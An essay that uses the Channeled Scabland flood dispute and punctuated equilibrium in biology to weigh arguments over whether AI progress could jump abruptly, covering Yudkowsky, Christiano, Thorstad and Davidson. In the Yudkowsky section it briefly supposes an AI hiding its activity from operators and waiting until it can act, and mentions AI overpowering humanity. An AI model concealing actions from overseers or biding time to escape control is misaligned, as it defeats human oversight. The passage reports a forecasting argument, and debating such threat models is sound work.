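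J Harlen Bretz was teaching high school science in Seattle around 1909 when he noticed an enormous dry waterfall on a new government map, with no river course leading to it. Geologists at the University of Washington could not explain it to him. *The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker 2008) traces the controversy that followed. Bretz became a geologist at the University of Chicago, and in 1922 he spent the first of eight summers doing fieldwork on the Columbia Plateau. His first paper, in 1923, avoided proposing a catastrophe, although he wrote that glacial water had swept more than 400 square miles clear of silt hills averaging 200 feet high. In a second paper that year, he called the event a "debacle" and attributed the whole landscape to one immense flood. By then he had tenure and sat on the editorial board of the journal that published the paper, and Baker suspects this was not a coincidence.

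Several features suggested that deep water had covered the region all at once. Channels split, rejoined and crossed the ridges between valleys in hundreds of places, as if the valleys had been too small to hold the flow. Mounds of gravel high above the valley floors had the shape and internal layers of bars that rivers build under water, so the water must have been deeper than the mounds were tall. Four outlets from one basin had floors at about the same height, but a river that used them one after another, cutting downward as it went, should have left them at different heights.

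In 1925 Bretz wrote that all the water from his proposed flood would have had to drain into the Snake and Columbia valleys, and that if those valleys showed no sign of great flooding, "the hypothesis is wrong". He found such signs at Wallula Gap, where the routes converge. He estimated that the water there had stood more than 200 meters above the modern river, and his colleague D. F. Higgins calculated a flow of nearly two million cubic meters per second. Bretz later traced flood deposits up the Snake valley to about 140 kilometers upstream of the nearest scabland channel. Rivers do not carry sediment upstream, but a flood that rose fast enough in the main valley would have poured backward into its tributaries.

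### Why geologists rejected the flood

In January 1927 Bretz presented his theory to the Geological Society of Washington, where several scientists from the US Geological Survey had prepared criticisms. W. C. Alden, who had not visited the area, objected to the quantity of water and to the idea that all the channels had formed within a short time. G. R. Mansfield doubted that water could erode basalt so quickly. Bretz had two possible sources for the water in mind, a sudden warming that melted the ice sheet and a volcanic eruption beneath it, and James Gilluly calculated that neither could have supplied the flow.

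Oscar Meinzer thought that the Columbia, swollen with meltwater, could have cut the four outlets by itself. He knew that they were level with one another, so he proposed that the river had cut them one at a time and that movements of the Earth had later brought them to the same height. His explanation needed only a river of familiar strength, but it relied on those movements leveling the outlets by coincidence.

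O'Connor, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *The Missoula and Bonneville floods*, accept that the lack of a known water source was a valid objection, but call the resistance to the flood's size dogmatic. They think the critics confused actualism with uniformity of rate. The critics deserve a little more credit, because Gilluly was right to reject both of the proposed sources, and a theory that requires an impossible amount of water has a serious problem, however well it fits the field evidence. The histories also favor Bretz. Baker's earlier account relies heavily on what Bretz told him in the 1970s, and Baker is also an author of the 2020 review, so the two are not independent.

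More rival theories appeared in the 1930s. Ira Allison agreed that the water had been high but attributed it to ice jams on the Columbia, and hoped that his version would make the flood "more generally acceptable". Edwin Hodge favored the explanation that glaciers and diverted streams had alternated over a long period. After debating Hodge in Pullman, Washington, Bretz invited the audience to drive out and look at the rocks. He used a kitchen colander to show that the silt contained no stones above a certain height, but below it contained pebbles of basalt and granite that deep water must have brought in.

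The most serious challenge came from Richard Foster Flint of Yale, who had built part of his reputation by refuting an earlier Yale geologist's claim that a giant flood had shaped landforms in Connecticut. In 1938 Flint attributed one of the main scabland tracts to "leisurely streams with normal discharge". He proposed that a lake had formed downstream and slowed the streams, which then filled their valleys with gravel. The streams wandered sideways across this fill, cutting into the silt hills. When the lake drained, they cut down again, sometimes across buried ridges, and left scraps of the old gravel surface standing as terraces, which Flint thought Bretz had mistaken for bars.

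Flint supported his theory with the Snake River near Twin Falls, Idaho, where he thought an ordinary river had carved similar scabland. As far as he knew, nobody had suggested an unusual flood there. In 1968 Harold Malde showed that a catastrophic flood from Lake Bonneville, the ice-age predecessor of the Great Salt Lake, had scoured that stretch too. AI forecasters who choose a set of "normal" technologies as a baseline could make the same mistake, because the cases they treat as smooth may contain jumps that nobody has looked for.

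### Lake Missoula and the giant ripples

In 1910 Joseph Pardee of the US Geological Survey had described a plausible source for the water, a huge ice-age lake in western Montana called Lake Missoula, which had formed behind a dam of glacial ice. He suggested it to Bretz in a 1925 letter. Bretz resisted the idea at first because he thought that the flood was older than the lake, that the lake held too little water, and that ice had covered the ground between the lake and the Scablands. By 1928 he had changed his mind, and in 1929 he proposed publicly that the ice dam had burst.

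Naming a source did not settle the matter, and Flint published his argument for leisurely streams nine years later. The existence of a large lake behind an ice dam doesn't alone show that the lake drained quickly.

Pardee supplied the missing evidence at a scientific meeting in Seattle in June 1940. On the floor of one of the old lake's basins, he had found ripple marks like those a current leaves in sand, but made of coarse gravel, up to 15 meters high and up to 150 meters apart. Only a very deep and fast current could have formed them, so the dam must have failed suddenly. At its largest, the lake held about 2,500 cubic kilometers of water. At the rate Higgins had calculated for Wallula Gap, it would have emptied in about two weeks. Present estimates of the peak flow there are several times higher.

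Pardee did not say where the water had gone, but his listeners could work it out. Flint, who had missed the talk, then led a field trip through the Scablands. At each stop he had chosen to illustrate his own theory, participants attributed the features to a flood from Lake Missoula.

Bretz returned to the Channeled Scabland in 1952, aged about seventy, with two colleagues, one of whom had the job of doubting every interpretation. They had new maps, excavations from an irrigation project and aerial photographs, which revealed giant ripples on top of many of the gravel bars. At Staircase Rapids, ripples covered a surface that Flint had described as a stream terrace. A small stream cutting into old gravel could not have made them. *Lake Missoula Floods and Channeled Scabland* (Bretz, 1969) includes a map of the region's known ripple sites.

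The results, published in 1956, persuaded most geologists. But a standard textbook still treated the subject as controversial in 1969, and Flint's 1971 textbook gave it one sentence. The Geological Society of America awarded Bretz its highest honor in 1979, when he was in his late nineties.

He had been wrong about the number of floods. Layers of flood sediment, many separated by volcanic ash, soil or other signs of elapsed time, record dozens of floods and probably more than a hundred. According to O'Connor and colleagues, the lake repeatedly refilled and emptied over at least three thousand years, at intervals that shrank from perhaps a century to a year or two. Glacial lakes still drain this way, though on a far smaller scale. The Scablands therefore support actualism and refute uniformity of rate, as Murchison would have expected.

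### What persuaded people

Most of the relevant observations were in print by 1930, but the dispute lasted forty years, which O'Connor and colleagues blame partly on personalities. Bretz was cantankerous, and Flint was powerful and may have held a grudge, since Bretz had sat on his doctoral committee and voted to fail him. Personal hostility probably slowed acceptance, but it does not explain why opinion changed when it did.

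From 1923 to 1927, Bretz could explain many features together with a flood, but he had no credible source for the water and convinced few people. After 1929 he had a source, Lake Missoula, which made a flood of the right size physically possible, yet well-informed geologists still preferred slower explanations. Opinion turned after 1940, when reports of gravel ripples showed that the flood had happened. Flint could account for channels, bars and level outlets by adding another lake or another episode of downcutting to his theory, but no number of additions could explain how a small stream built ripples 15 meters high.

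### Yudkowsky's argument from thresholds

Yudkowsky, like Murchison, accepts that the underlying process is constant. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he says that every development is continuous on some level, but that the world can still change abruptly. His favorite example is the first nuclear reactor, built in a Chicago squash court. A reactor's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. A tiny, smooth increase in this factor from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies away into one that grows. After ten thousand rounds, a reactor at 0.999 would have about one neutron left for every 22,000 it started with, while a reactor at 1.001 would have about 22,000 times as many as it started with.

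He concludes that forecasters cannot use a smooth curve for one measure to predict when qualitatively new abilities will arrive. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, applies this to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Forecasters may be able to extend the line by a year or two, it argues, but nobody knows in advance what perplexity corresponds to what level of chess, let alone to the ability to overpower humanity. This somewhat overstates the ignorance, since researchers can predict average scores on familiar tests fairly well. But they do so by fitting earlier results on the same tests, and no such results exist for an ability that no system has yet had.

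Christiano assumes that an AI slightly worse than another would have almost as much effect on the world. Yudkowsky disputes this assumption, which he thinks can fail at several points between a technology and its consequences. A system with nineteen of twenty crucial insights need not have 95 percent of the ability of one with all twenty. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful airplane, but these were not working airplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed.

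Even when an AI's abilities rise smoothly, their usefulness may rise abruptly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well and wait, whereas one that can hide everything has a reason to act. Regulation can have a similar effect, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay close to its old trend until an AI can get around such obstacles, which means he does not expect Christiano's four-year doubling to happen.

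Yudkowsky's last and most important point concerns systems that improve their own design. Christiano holds that a mediocre self-improver will come before a great one. Yudkowsky agrees but asks how long before. If each improvement makes the next one easier to find, a small gain in ability could be enough for improvements that would have died out to build on one another instead, as in the reactor. The mediocre version might then precede the great one by a month or even an hour.

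The argument is coherent but difficult to test in advance. Yudkowsky predicts that after any jump people will be able to point to precursors, so finding precursors does not count against his view. He also predicts fairly normal economic growth until very late, as does someone who expects no takeoff at all, so normal growth before then cannot distinguish the two views.

### Humans and chimpanzees

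Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's but similar in its general plan. Natural selection shaped early humans for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brain could also handle metallurgy and nuclear physics with no further biological change. Chimpanzees have not made even proportionally smaller progress in these fields. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a mind can sometimes make it capable in a great many fields at once.

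Christiano replies that evolution did not select for technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness. Evolution favored individuals who left more offspring, and a chimpanzee slightly better at passing on knowledge would have gained little, even if its distant descendants might have gained a great deal. He thinks this explains the human case more simply than the idea that intelligence is unlike all other technologies. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution and denies that AI training must repeat it.

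Yudkowsky concedes that if people aim for general ability, the curve should look at least somewhat different from the one evolution followed. But Christiano has given a reason why the old curve may not apply, without deriving a new one. Evolution works by adding a modest number of genes to an animal that already functions, so the human case still shows that a short path exists from narrow to very broad ability. Developers may want a useful halfway version, but they can build one only if halfway versions are possible.

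A simple model of culture shows how an abrupt change could occur even when selection favors the trait that matters. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The skill then passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) learners, counting the one who gets it wrong. That is 10 learners when *p* is 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Each equal increase in accuracy makes knowledge last longer by more than the one before, and a species that keeps its knowledge can add to it. But the model treats all skills alike. In reality, animals could pass on easy skills long before hard ones, which would spread the transition over a longer period.

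The disagreement is over whether partly general minds are useful. Since 2021, companies have deployed language models with broad but uneven abilities on a large scale. This favors Christiano, because these models are the kind of partly general system whose usefulness was in doubt. It does not rule out a later threshold, since Yudkowsky allowed in 2021 that shallow, wide-ranging systems might arrive before deeper ones. Human evolution is also a single case, and nobody can rerun it with selection for engineering skill to see whether the jump disappears.

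### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* challenges the claim about self-improvement. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and asks why it should then surpass it by several orders of magnitude. Even exponential growth may be too slow, since intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most writers who predict an "intelligence explosion" therefore assume that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026.

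He thinks that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it:

- **Ideas become harder to find.** Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule, but the research effort needed to sustain this rose eighteenfold. In medicine, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
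- **Bottlenecks limit the whole.** If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the computation runs only ten times faster.
- **Physical limits intervene.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Performance lags behind its inputs.** In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains.

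Thorstad then argues that the positive arguments are weak. The philosopher David Chalmers supports the claim that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems with one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is little evidence of what would happen in the thousandth round of improvement. Bostrom assumes that progress becomes easier as AI becomes more intelligent, and cites a historical doubling of capacity at roughly constant effort. The eighteenfold rise in effort contradicts this.

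Later evidence bears on two of Thorstad's premises. He invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially. The length of task that AI systems can complete, called their time horizon, has grown that way, though it remains debatable whether hours of human work are a good unit of intelligence. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported a faster fall in pretraining loss, which casts doubt on the premise that ideas become harder to find, unless a matching rise in research effort and computing power explains the faster fall. Neither result removes the bottlenecks or the physical limits.

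Those limits may also be less reassuring than they seem. When Lake Bonneville overflowed, the escaping water cut into soft sediment at the outlet. The deeper outlet let out more water, which cut deeper still. Hard rock eventually acted as a bottleneck and stopped the process, but by then the lake had dropped more than 100 meters and lost about half its water. A self-reinforcing process can therefore do enormous damage even if it is certain to stop. Thorstad argues against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude, but an abrupt takeoff might need much less growth than that.

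### Whether AI has a Lake Missoula

The most likely counterpart to the lake is a stock of improvements that AI systems could make quickly once they were good enough at AI research. Yudkowsky describes a working system that its owners run on a hundred times as many chips and that uses the extra thinking to redesign itself. Computing power could also accumulate while researchers overlook an important idea, then allow a sudden advance when they find it. Christiano would answer that competition acts like an open outlet, because developers use each improvement as soon as it becomes available and no large stock can build up.

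Pardee described his lake fifteen years before he connected it with the flood, and geologists could estimate its volume without assuming that a flood had occurred. Forecasters can count computer chips, but they have no comparable way to measure how much improvement remains to be found or how fast an AI could find it. The catastrophist case about AI is weakest here because the size of its possible source is unknown, as it was for the volcano under the ice that Bretz suggested in 1927.

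The case for an abrupt AI takeoff has no physical evidence like the giant ripples that supported Bretz's flood, because the predicted event has not happened. Human evolution left traces of an earlier leap, but in a different process. The closest evidence would be a gain in AI ability too large to be explained by growth in computing power, data and human research effort, just as the ripples were too large to have been formed by Flint's streams. Those who expect an abrupt takeoff could also say where such a gain must appear first if they are right, following Bretz's example of 1925.

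Smooth trends in AI progress would not settle whether an abrupt change is coming. Lake Missoula filled with meltwater before each flood, perhaps quite steadily. Someone who recorded only its level could have drawn an accurate trend line without learning when the ice dam would fail. To predict that, they would also have needed to know how much water the dam could hold back.

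## The case for long stability broken by short bursts

In his 1869 address, *Geological Reform*, Huxley used a clock to argue that catastrophists and uniformitarians were studying the same machine. He said that the striking of the clock "is essentially a catastrophe", and imagined "two schools of clock-theorists", one studying the hammer and the other the pendulum. Catastrophists could also cite the clock to show that constant laws allow violent events.

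This suggests a third position in the dispute over rates. On this view, change comes in short bursts separated by long quiet periods, rather than at the steady rates Lyell assumed, but both the bursts and the quiet periods result from causes no stronger than those at work today. The clock shows that such a history is possible, but gives no reason to expect quiet periods in nature, and a listener who has heard it strike twice at irregular intervals cannot say when it will strike again. In 1972, two paleontologists proposed a mechanism for this pattern in the history of species.

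### How a species could appear suddenly

Darwin expected the rocks to be full of intermediate forms linking each species to its ancestor. They were not, and he blamed the imperfection of the fossil record. Most paleontologists accepted this explanation for the next century. Niles Eldredge, who worked on trilobites, and Stephen Jay Gould, who worked on land snails, attacked it in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972). They coined "phyletic gradualism" for the view that an entire population turns slowly and evenly into a new species, over all or most of its range. Anyone who holds this view will treat every break in a series of fossils as a gap in the record.

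Eldredge and Gould complained that explaining abrupt changes by gaps in the rock record made gradualism almost impossible to refute. One of their examples was a 1970 study of fossil snails called *Pelicaria*, in which the shells change abruptly from one level to the next. The study said that sediment had probably stopped settling for a time, but according to Eldredge and Gould it cited no evidence from the rocks for this.

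They took their alternative from biologists who study living animals, most of whom believed that a new species forms when geography separates a population from the rest of its kind, a process called allopatric speciation. A small group becomes isolated at the edge of the species' range, where conditions are unusual and selection is strong. Because the group is small, it can change quickly. Eventually its members can no longer breed with the parent species, so the two remain distinct if they meet again. Once the new species has adapted to its surroundings, it changes little. If it prospers, it spreads, sometimes into its ancestor's territory.

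Intermediate animals did exist on this account, but they were few, lived in a small area and did not last long, so their fossils are rarely found. As a rough illustration, suppose that a species lasts five million years, that the first 50,000 years are spent evolving from its ancestor, and that the founding population occupies 1 percent of the later range. If fossils form at the same rate everywhere, only about one in 10,000 of the species' fossils will come from the transition, and all of those will lie in one small district. A collector anywhere else will find the ancestor in one bed and the fully formed descendant in the next, even if no sediment is missing, because the descendant evolved elsewhere and then migrated in. On this view, Lyell's antiquary would sometimes be right to infer an abrupt switch from Greek to Italian, because Italians had moved in.

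If species diverge gradually, a descendant should differ least from its ancestor when it first appears. Eldredge and Gould instead expected the difference to be at least as large then as at any later time. They also expected measurements of a species to fluctuate around an average, without a trend, through successive beds, and to vary more from place to place than from bed to bed.

Eldredge's trilobites show what a paleontologist can gain by searching in more than one place. *Phacops rana* lived in the seas that covered much of North America in the Devonian period. The lenses of its eyes were arranged in vertical columns, whose number was nearly constant within each population. In the rocks of the continental interior the number drops from 18 to 17, and later to 15, with no intermediate forms, a gap that a gradualist would attribute to missing beds. In central New York, on the edge of the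 animal's range, Eldredge found a population in which some individuals had 18 columns, some had a shrunken first column and a few had lost it. All later specimens from New York have 17. The inland populations kept 18 until the sea withdrew from the interior and they apparently died out. When the sea returned, trilobites with 17 columns came with it. A similar mixed population in New York precedes the drop to 15.

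The evidence for each transition comes from a single sample. It is still better than explaining the lack of intermediates by missing beds, because Eldredge predicted where the intermediates should be, so other collectors could look there.

### Why stasis counts as evidence

The trilobites also went for long periods without any change in their number of columns. Paleontologists had tended to overlook stasis because they were looking for evolution and saw an unchanging species as a failure to find it. Eldredge and Gould thought stasis was the more informative observation. Missing beds can hide a transition, but they cannot make the samples on either side of a gap look alike. If most species were changing steadily, even a very patchy series of samples should show a change from each sample to the next. Gould and Eldredge later summarized this argument as "stasis is data".

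In 1972 Eldredge and Gould had few such data. They admitted that there was "little hard evidence to support either view", and that their own theory was as much a preconception as the one they were attacking. They explained stasis by suggesting that each species inherits, from the small population that founded it, a well-buffered system of development that resists change. Biologists had usually said that interbreeding holds a species together by diluting local adaptations, but by then some doubted that distant populations interbreed enough for this.

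If species hardly change, the long trends in the fossil record need another explanation. Eldredge and Gould proposed that new species diverge from their ancestors in all directions, but that those that diverge in some directions survive more often. The average body size in a group of animals could then increase over millions of years even though no species in the group grew larger. Someone who plotted that average might draw a smooth line through a succession of static species.

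Gould's own snails from Bermuda show how easily such a line can mislead. Over the last 300,000 years, one lineage seems to have given rise four separate times to snails that kept a juvenile form as adults. When three of these offshoots are arranged by age, one feature of the shell opening increases steadily, as if each had evolved from the one before. But their locations and other features of their shells suggested that they had arisen independently.

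### Cheetham's bryozoans

The most famous test of the theory used bryozoans, tiny animals that live in colonies and build mineral skeletons. The individuals in a colony are genetically identical, so a paleontologist can measure how much they vary for reasons other than inheritance. In the 1980s Alan Cheetham of the Smithsonian Institution studied a genus called *Metrarabdotos*, using fossils from a long series of beds in the Dominican Republic. He measured dozens of skeletal features, sorted the specimens statistically into species and put the samples in order of age. He then estimated how fast each species had been changing and asked whether change at that speed could have produced the differences between species.

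Cheetham unexpectedly found that most species persisted for millions of years with little net change, while new ones appeared fully formed between one sample and the next. The samples were, on average, about 160,000 years apart.

This design risks circular reasoning. Cheetham recognized species by their shape, so any abrupt change of shape would count as a new species, and each species would look stable partly because of how he had defined it. The biologist Jeremy Jackson raised the problem before the first paper came out. As Cheetham (2014) recalls, Jackson said that any discovery of punctuated equilibrium depends on "our ability to recognize species", and challenged him to test his methods on living animals. They began the project in 1986 with bryozoans from both coasts of Panama. Cheetham sorted living colonies by their skeletons alone, and he and Jackson compared these groups with evidence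 from the animals' proteins and from offspring raised in the same conditions. The skeletal groups closely matched the genetic ones.

That result supports Cheetham's identification of species but not necessarily his conclusion about rates. Paleontologists later reanalyzed the part of his data that was detailed enough for modern statistical methods. They found no difference in speed, strength of selection or direction between change within a lineage and change at the origin of a new species, and random drift could have produced both. This doesn't prove that no difference exists, especially since they could test only part of the data, but *Metrarabdotos* is no longer a decisive case.

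The wider evidence for stasis is stronger. *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, a review of more recent studies, reports widespread stasis and only rare gradual change. Other researchers who have run statistical tests across many fossil lineages get more mixed results. The review also notes that the definition of stasis has drifted, which makes it harder to compare counts across studies. Evidence that species are often stable does not show that most change happens when they split.

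### The population geneticists' reply

Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin responded to the theory in 1982, accepting that the fossil record might show long stability and rapid change but arguing that standard genetics already explained both. In stable conditions, individuals close to the average often leave the most offspring, so selection holds the average in place until conditions change and selection shifts it. They saw no need to assume that a special system buffers species against change, or that new species form whenever shapes change.

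The argument depends on how much longer a geological bed takes to form than a generation lasts. Suppose selection shifts the average of some trait by a thousandth of a standard deviation each generation. Few biologists in the field would notice so small a shift. After 5,000 generations, the average has moved by five standard deviations, and the new population barely overlaps with the old one. If the animal breeds once a year, this takes 5,000 years, which will look like an instant in a bed that took 50,000 years to form. A change that looks sudden to a paleontologist may therefore have been too slow for anyone alive at the time to see.

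In 1985 Charles Newman, Joel Cohen and Claude Kipnis showed that bursts can occur even if conditions never change. They modeled a population that can be well adapted in two different ways, with less fit forms in between. Picture two hills separated by a valley, where height stands for fitness. Selection keeps the population near the top of one hill, and random drift occasionally carries it across. In models of this kind, the average wait for a crossing grows in proportion to

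(fitness at the peak ÷ fitness in the valley)^(2*N*),

where *N* is the effective size of the population. If fitness in the valley is 1 percent lower, this factor is about 7.5 for a population of 100 and more than 500 million for a population of 1,000. The crossing itself is quick by comparison, and its length depends only weakly on the size of the population. The model works much like Huxley's clock, since the same small random changes go on all the time and produce long stability with an occasional rapid shift.

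The calculation also seems to favor Eldredge and Gould's small populations, which cross valleys far more easily than large ones, but experiments have given this idea little support. *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021), on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, points out that researchers have repeatedly reduced populations to as few as two individuals without ever seeing even the beginning of a barrier to interbreeding. These experiments run for far fewer than 5,000 generations, so they cannot rule out a slower effect, but they count against the rapid genetic upheaval Eldredge and Gould had in mind.

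The 1972 paper could have survived much of this criticism, because Eldredge and Gould had borrowed their mechanism from biologists and wrote that paleontologists "cannot generate new mechanisms" from fossils. Gould became more ambitious afterward. Dresow (2025) writes in *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s* that the vision of paleontology Gould promoted just before the paper differed starkly from the one he promoted later. The critics' main point holds against either version, because a fossil record of stability and bursts does not show what caused the bursts.

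### Bursts where lineages split

Researchers can also look for bursts without watching a lineage change bed by bed. If change is concentrated where lineages split, then a species with many splits in its ancestry should have changed more than one with few, even if both have been evolving for the same length of time. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, built this idea into a statistical model that reconstructs family trees. For each branch of a tree they write

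total change = clock rate × relative rate × time + burst.

The first part grows with time, at a rate that can vary between branches. The burst occurs at the split and does not depend on how long the branch lasts. The model also estimates how many side branches died out or left no sample, because each hidden split would have added a burst. Douglas and colleagues ask whether the data support this model over one without bursts.

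They first tested the method on invented data with a known answer. With 500 characters per species, it picked the right model in 150 of 200 trials and was inconclusive in the other 50.

The clearest real case was the cephalopods, the group that includes squids, octopuses and nautiluses. Douglas and colleagues used 153 anatomical traits from 27 living and 52 fossil members, and estimated that 99 percent of the change occurred at splits. Gradual change would have altered fewer than two traits in 500 million years, while an average split would have altered about seven. Bursts accounted for a much smaller share of the change in a family of ancient enzymes (27 percent) and in the vocabulary of the Indo-European languages (24 percent). In a standard collection of 11 genetic datasets, five favored bursts, three counted against them and three were unclear.

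The 99 percent figure needs some caution because it relies on an estimated 111 splits that nobody has observed. Douglas and colleagues call one of the largest bursts, on the branch leading to the living nautilus, a false positive, since the animal looks the same as its ancient fossil relative. They also note that some traits depend on one another. A cephalopod that loses its shell changes every trait describing the shell at once, and a model that treats these traits as separate will show a burst. The mixed results are more informative than the highest one. Bursts at splits seem to be common but far from universal, and in most of the cases that have them, gradual change accounts for a large part of the total change.

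Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022) reach a different conclusion about mammals in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*. They find large, abrupt shifts in the family tree, but can explain them as random walks with a bias in one direction, made up of ordinary small steps. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because a rapid series of small steps would appear as a burst in the model that Douglas and colleagues use.

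### Bursts in electronic components

The record of technology is far better than the fossil record, because manufacturers publish what their products can do and when they went on sale. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) collected about 1.74 million product records from the catalogs of two large distributors of electronic components. They defined a capability as one measurable attribute of one type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they found the level that only the best 1 percent of each year's new products reached, and counted an advance when this level rose at least 26 percent above its previous record.

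M'Hamdi and Jeong studied 29 hand-picked capabilities in detail. They found 63 episodes, or unbroken runs of years with an advance, and 49 of these (77.8 percent) lasted a single observed year. They also examined 73 three-year periods that began with an advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79.3 percent of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, whereas steady growth would have made its share a third. But memory clock speeds rose more gradually, and the output current of one type of voltage regulator hardly changed.

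These figures rule out rapid, steady progress, which would have produced long runs of advances, but they may show only that advances are rare. If advances happen at random, with the same probability *p* every year, the share of episodes that last one year is 1 − *p*. In a larger sample of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong counted 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11 percent. If the hand-picked capabilities advanced equally often, chance alone would make about 89 percent of episodes last a single year, which is more than the 77.8 percent observed. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but it means that no special mechanism is needed to explain the observed share. M'Hamdi and Jeong agree that to establish punctuated equilibrium they would have to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare events, which they have not yet done. They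 also acknowledge that a measure based on past records creates steps by itself.

Their forecasting test is more useful for anticipating bursts. They tried to predict which of the 204 capabilities would advance in a given year, using a model trained only on earlier years. A simple version used four facts about each capability's history, such as its recent growth and the time since its last advance. A fuller version added 20 facts about the market, including the number of leading manufacturers, the growth of the product range and recent advances in related capabilities.

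The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored the forecasts by the probability that the model ranks a case with an advance above a case without one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the fuller version scored 0.042 lower on average than the version without the extra information. It was also overconfident. When it gave an advance a 30 to 40 percent chance, one followed only 10 percent of the time. The market data may have been the wrong kind, since the catalogs don't record sales or prices, and a model with 24 inputs can easily make poor forecasts when advances are so rare. The timing of past advances didn't help much either. Once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall rate, they found no clear sign that an advance becomes more likely the longer a capability has gone without one.

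Most products stay well behind the best. For the typical hand-picked capability, only about 1.5 percent of product records came within three-quarters of the record level. Old designs remain on sale because they are good enough and replacing them is expensive. This resembles the fossil pattern in one respect, since an ancestor can persist unchanged long after a more capable descendant appears elsewhere.

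### A punctuated history of AI

In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) apply the theory to AI. They divide AI's history since 1943 into five eras, some named after geological eras, and divide the current era into four epochs. The boundaries are famous events, including the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They conclude that AI advances through long periods of stasis and sudden transitions.

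To test this, Baciak and colleagues would have had to choose a measure of AI progress in advance, show that it stayed nearly flat within each era, and compare the result with a smoother alternative. They acknowledge that they instead chose the boundaries between eras in retrospect, because the events were known to be important. AI also made progress during the supposed periods of stasis. Between 2012 and 2017, which they treat as a single era, it learned to beat the best human Go players. They also call the shrinking interval between transitions the "defining signature" of punctuated equilibrium, but Eldredge and Gould never predicted that bursts would come closer together.

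They do propose a way to detect a transition. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly use is spread across different AI systems:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is each system's share of use. A transition occurs when *H* rises faster than some critical rate. They never set the critical rate or calculate *H* from data, and leave this to future work, yet they state that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 met the criterion. The measure has a further problem. If one system has 90 percent of the market and another has 10, *H* is about 0.33. If they then trade places, *H* is again 0.33, although the market has turned over completely. And if one system drives out all its rivals, *H* falls, so the test would miss the kind of takeover that worries catastrophists most.

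DeepSeek R1 also shows why the choice of measure matters when describing a jump. After its release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. But according to Baciak and colleagues, R1 matched the performance of an OpenAI model that was already available, at a much lower reported cost. The price surprised investors, but the best available performance hardly changed.

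The only quantitative evidence that Baciak and colleagues offer for a change in capability is an outside analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the best systems gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. They call this confirmation of punctuated equilibrium. The analysis does show a change of rate, but punctuated equilibrium requires stasis followed by a short burst, and these systems were already improving before a faster rate that continued for years. The change also came five months before September 2024, where they had drawn the boundary. They interpret it as an early sign of the transition, but they set no limit on how early such a sign may come, so almost any date would have fit. They also report that the longest stretches of unsupervised work by Anthropic's coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within a few months, and that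 the rise was smooth across model releases. They assume the punctuated pattern and find episodes to illustrate it.

### Fast but continuous takeoff

The distinction between fast and discontinuous change is a more promising link to AI, and biologists also drew it while arguing about Eldredge and Gould. Ernst Mayr's work on isolated populations lies behind the 1972 theory, and *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)*, a guide to the controversy, quotes him on "the independence of gradualness and evolutionary rate".

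Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the economics of AI, reached a similar view of takeoff in a model he published in 2023. He measures takeoff from when AI could perform 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to when it could perform all of them. In his central case, this requires developers to increase the effective computing power used in training about 10,000-fold, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Each increase lets AI perform somewhat more of the tasks, including some of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so the next increase comes sooner. The tasks that only people can do slow the process, but fewer of them remain at each stage.

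Everything in the model changes continuously. The transition takes four tenfold increases in effective computing power, so at one increase per year it would last four years. If AI's help cut the time for each of the last two increases to six months, it would last three years, which is close to Davidson's median estimate. Monthly measurements would show a curve that steepens without a break, but a historian with only one measurement per decade would see a leap from AI that assists with a minority of tasks to AI that can do everything.

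Davidson's takeoff resembles a punctuation in that small steps add up to a change that looks sudden on a longer timescale. But it doesn't follow a period of stability. AI in his model is already improving quickly before takeoff, and nothing keeps it stable the way selection keeps a species stable. The bursts also have different causes. In Eldredge and Gould's theory, a new species changes fast because its population is small and isolated, while AI in Davidson's model speeds up because it contributes to its own development.

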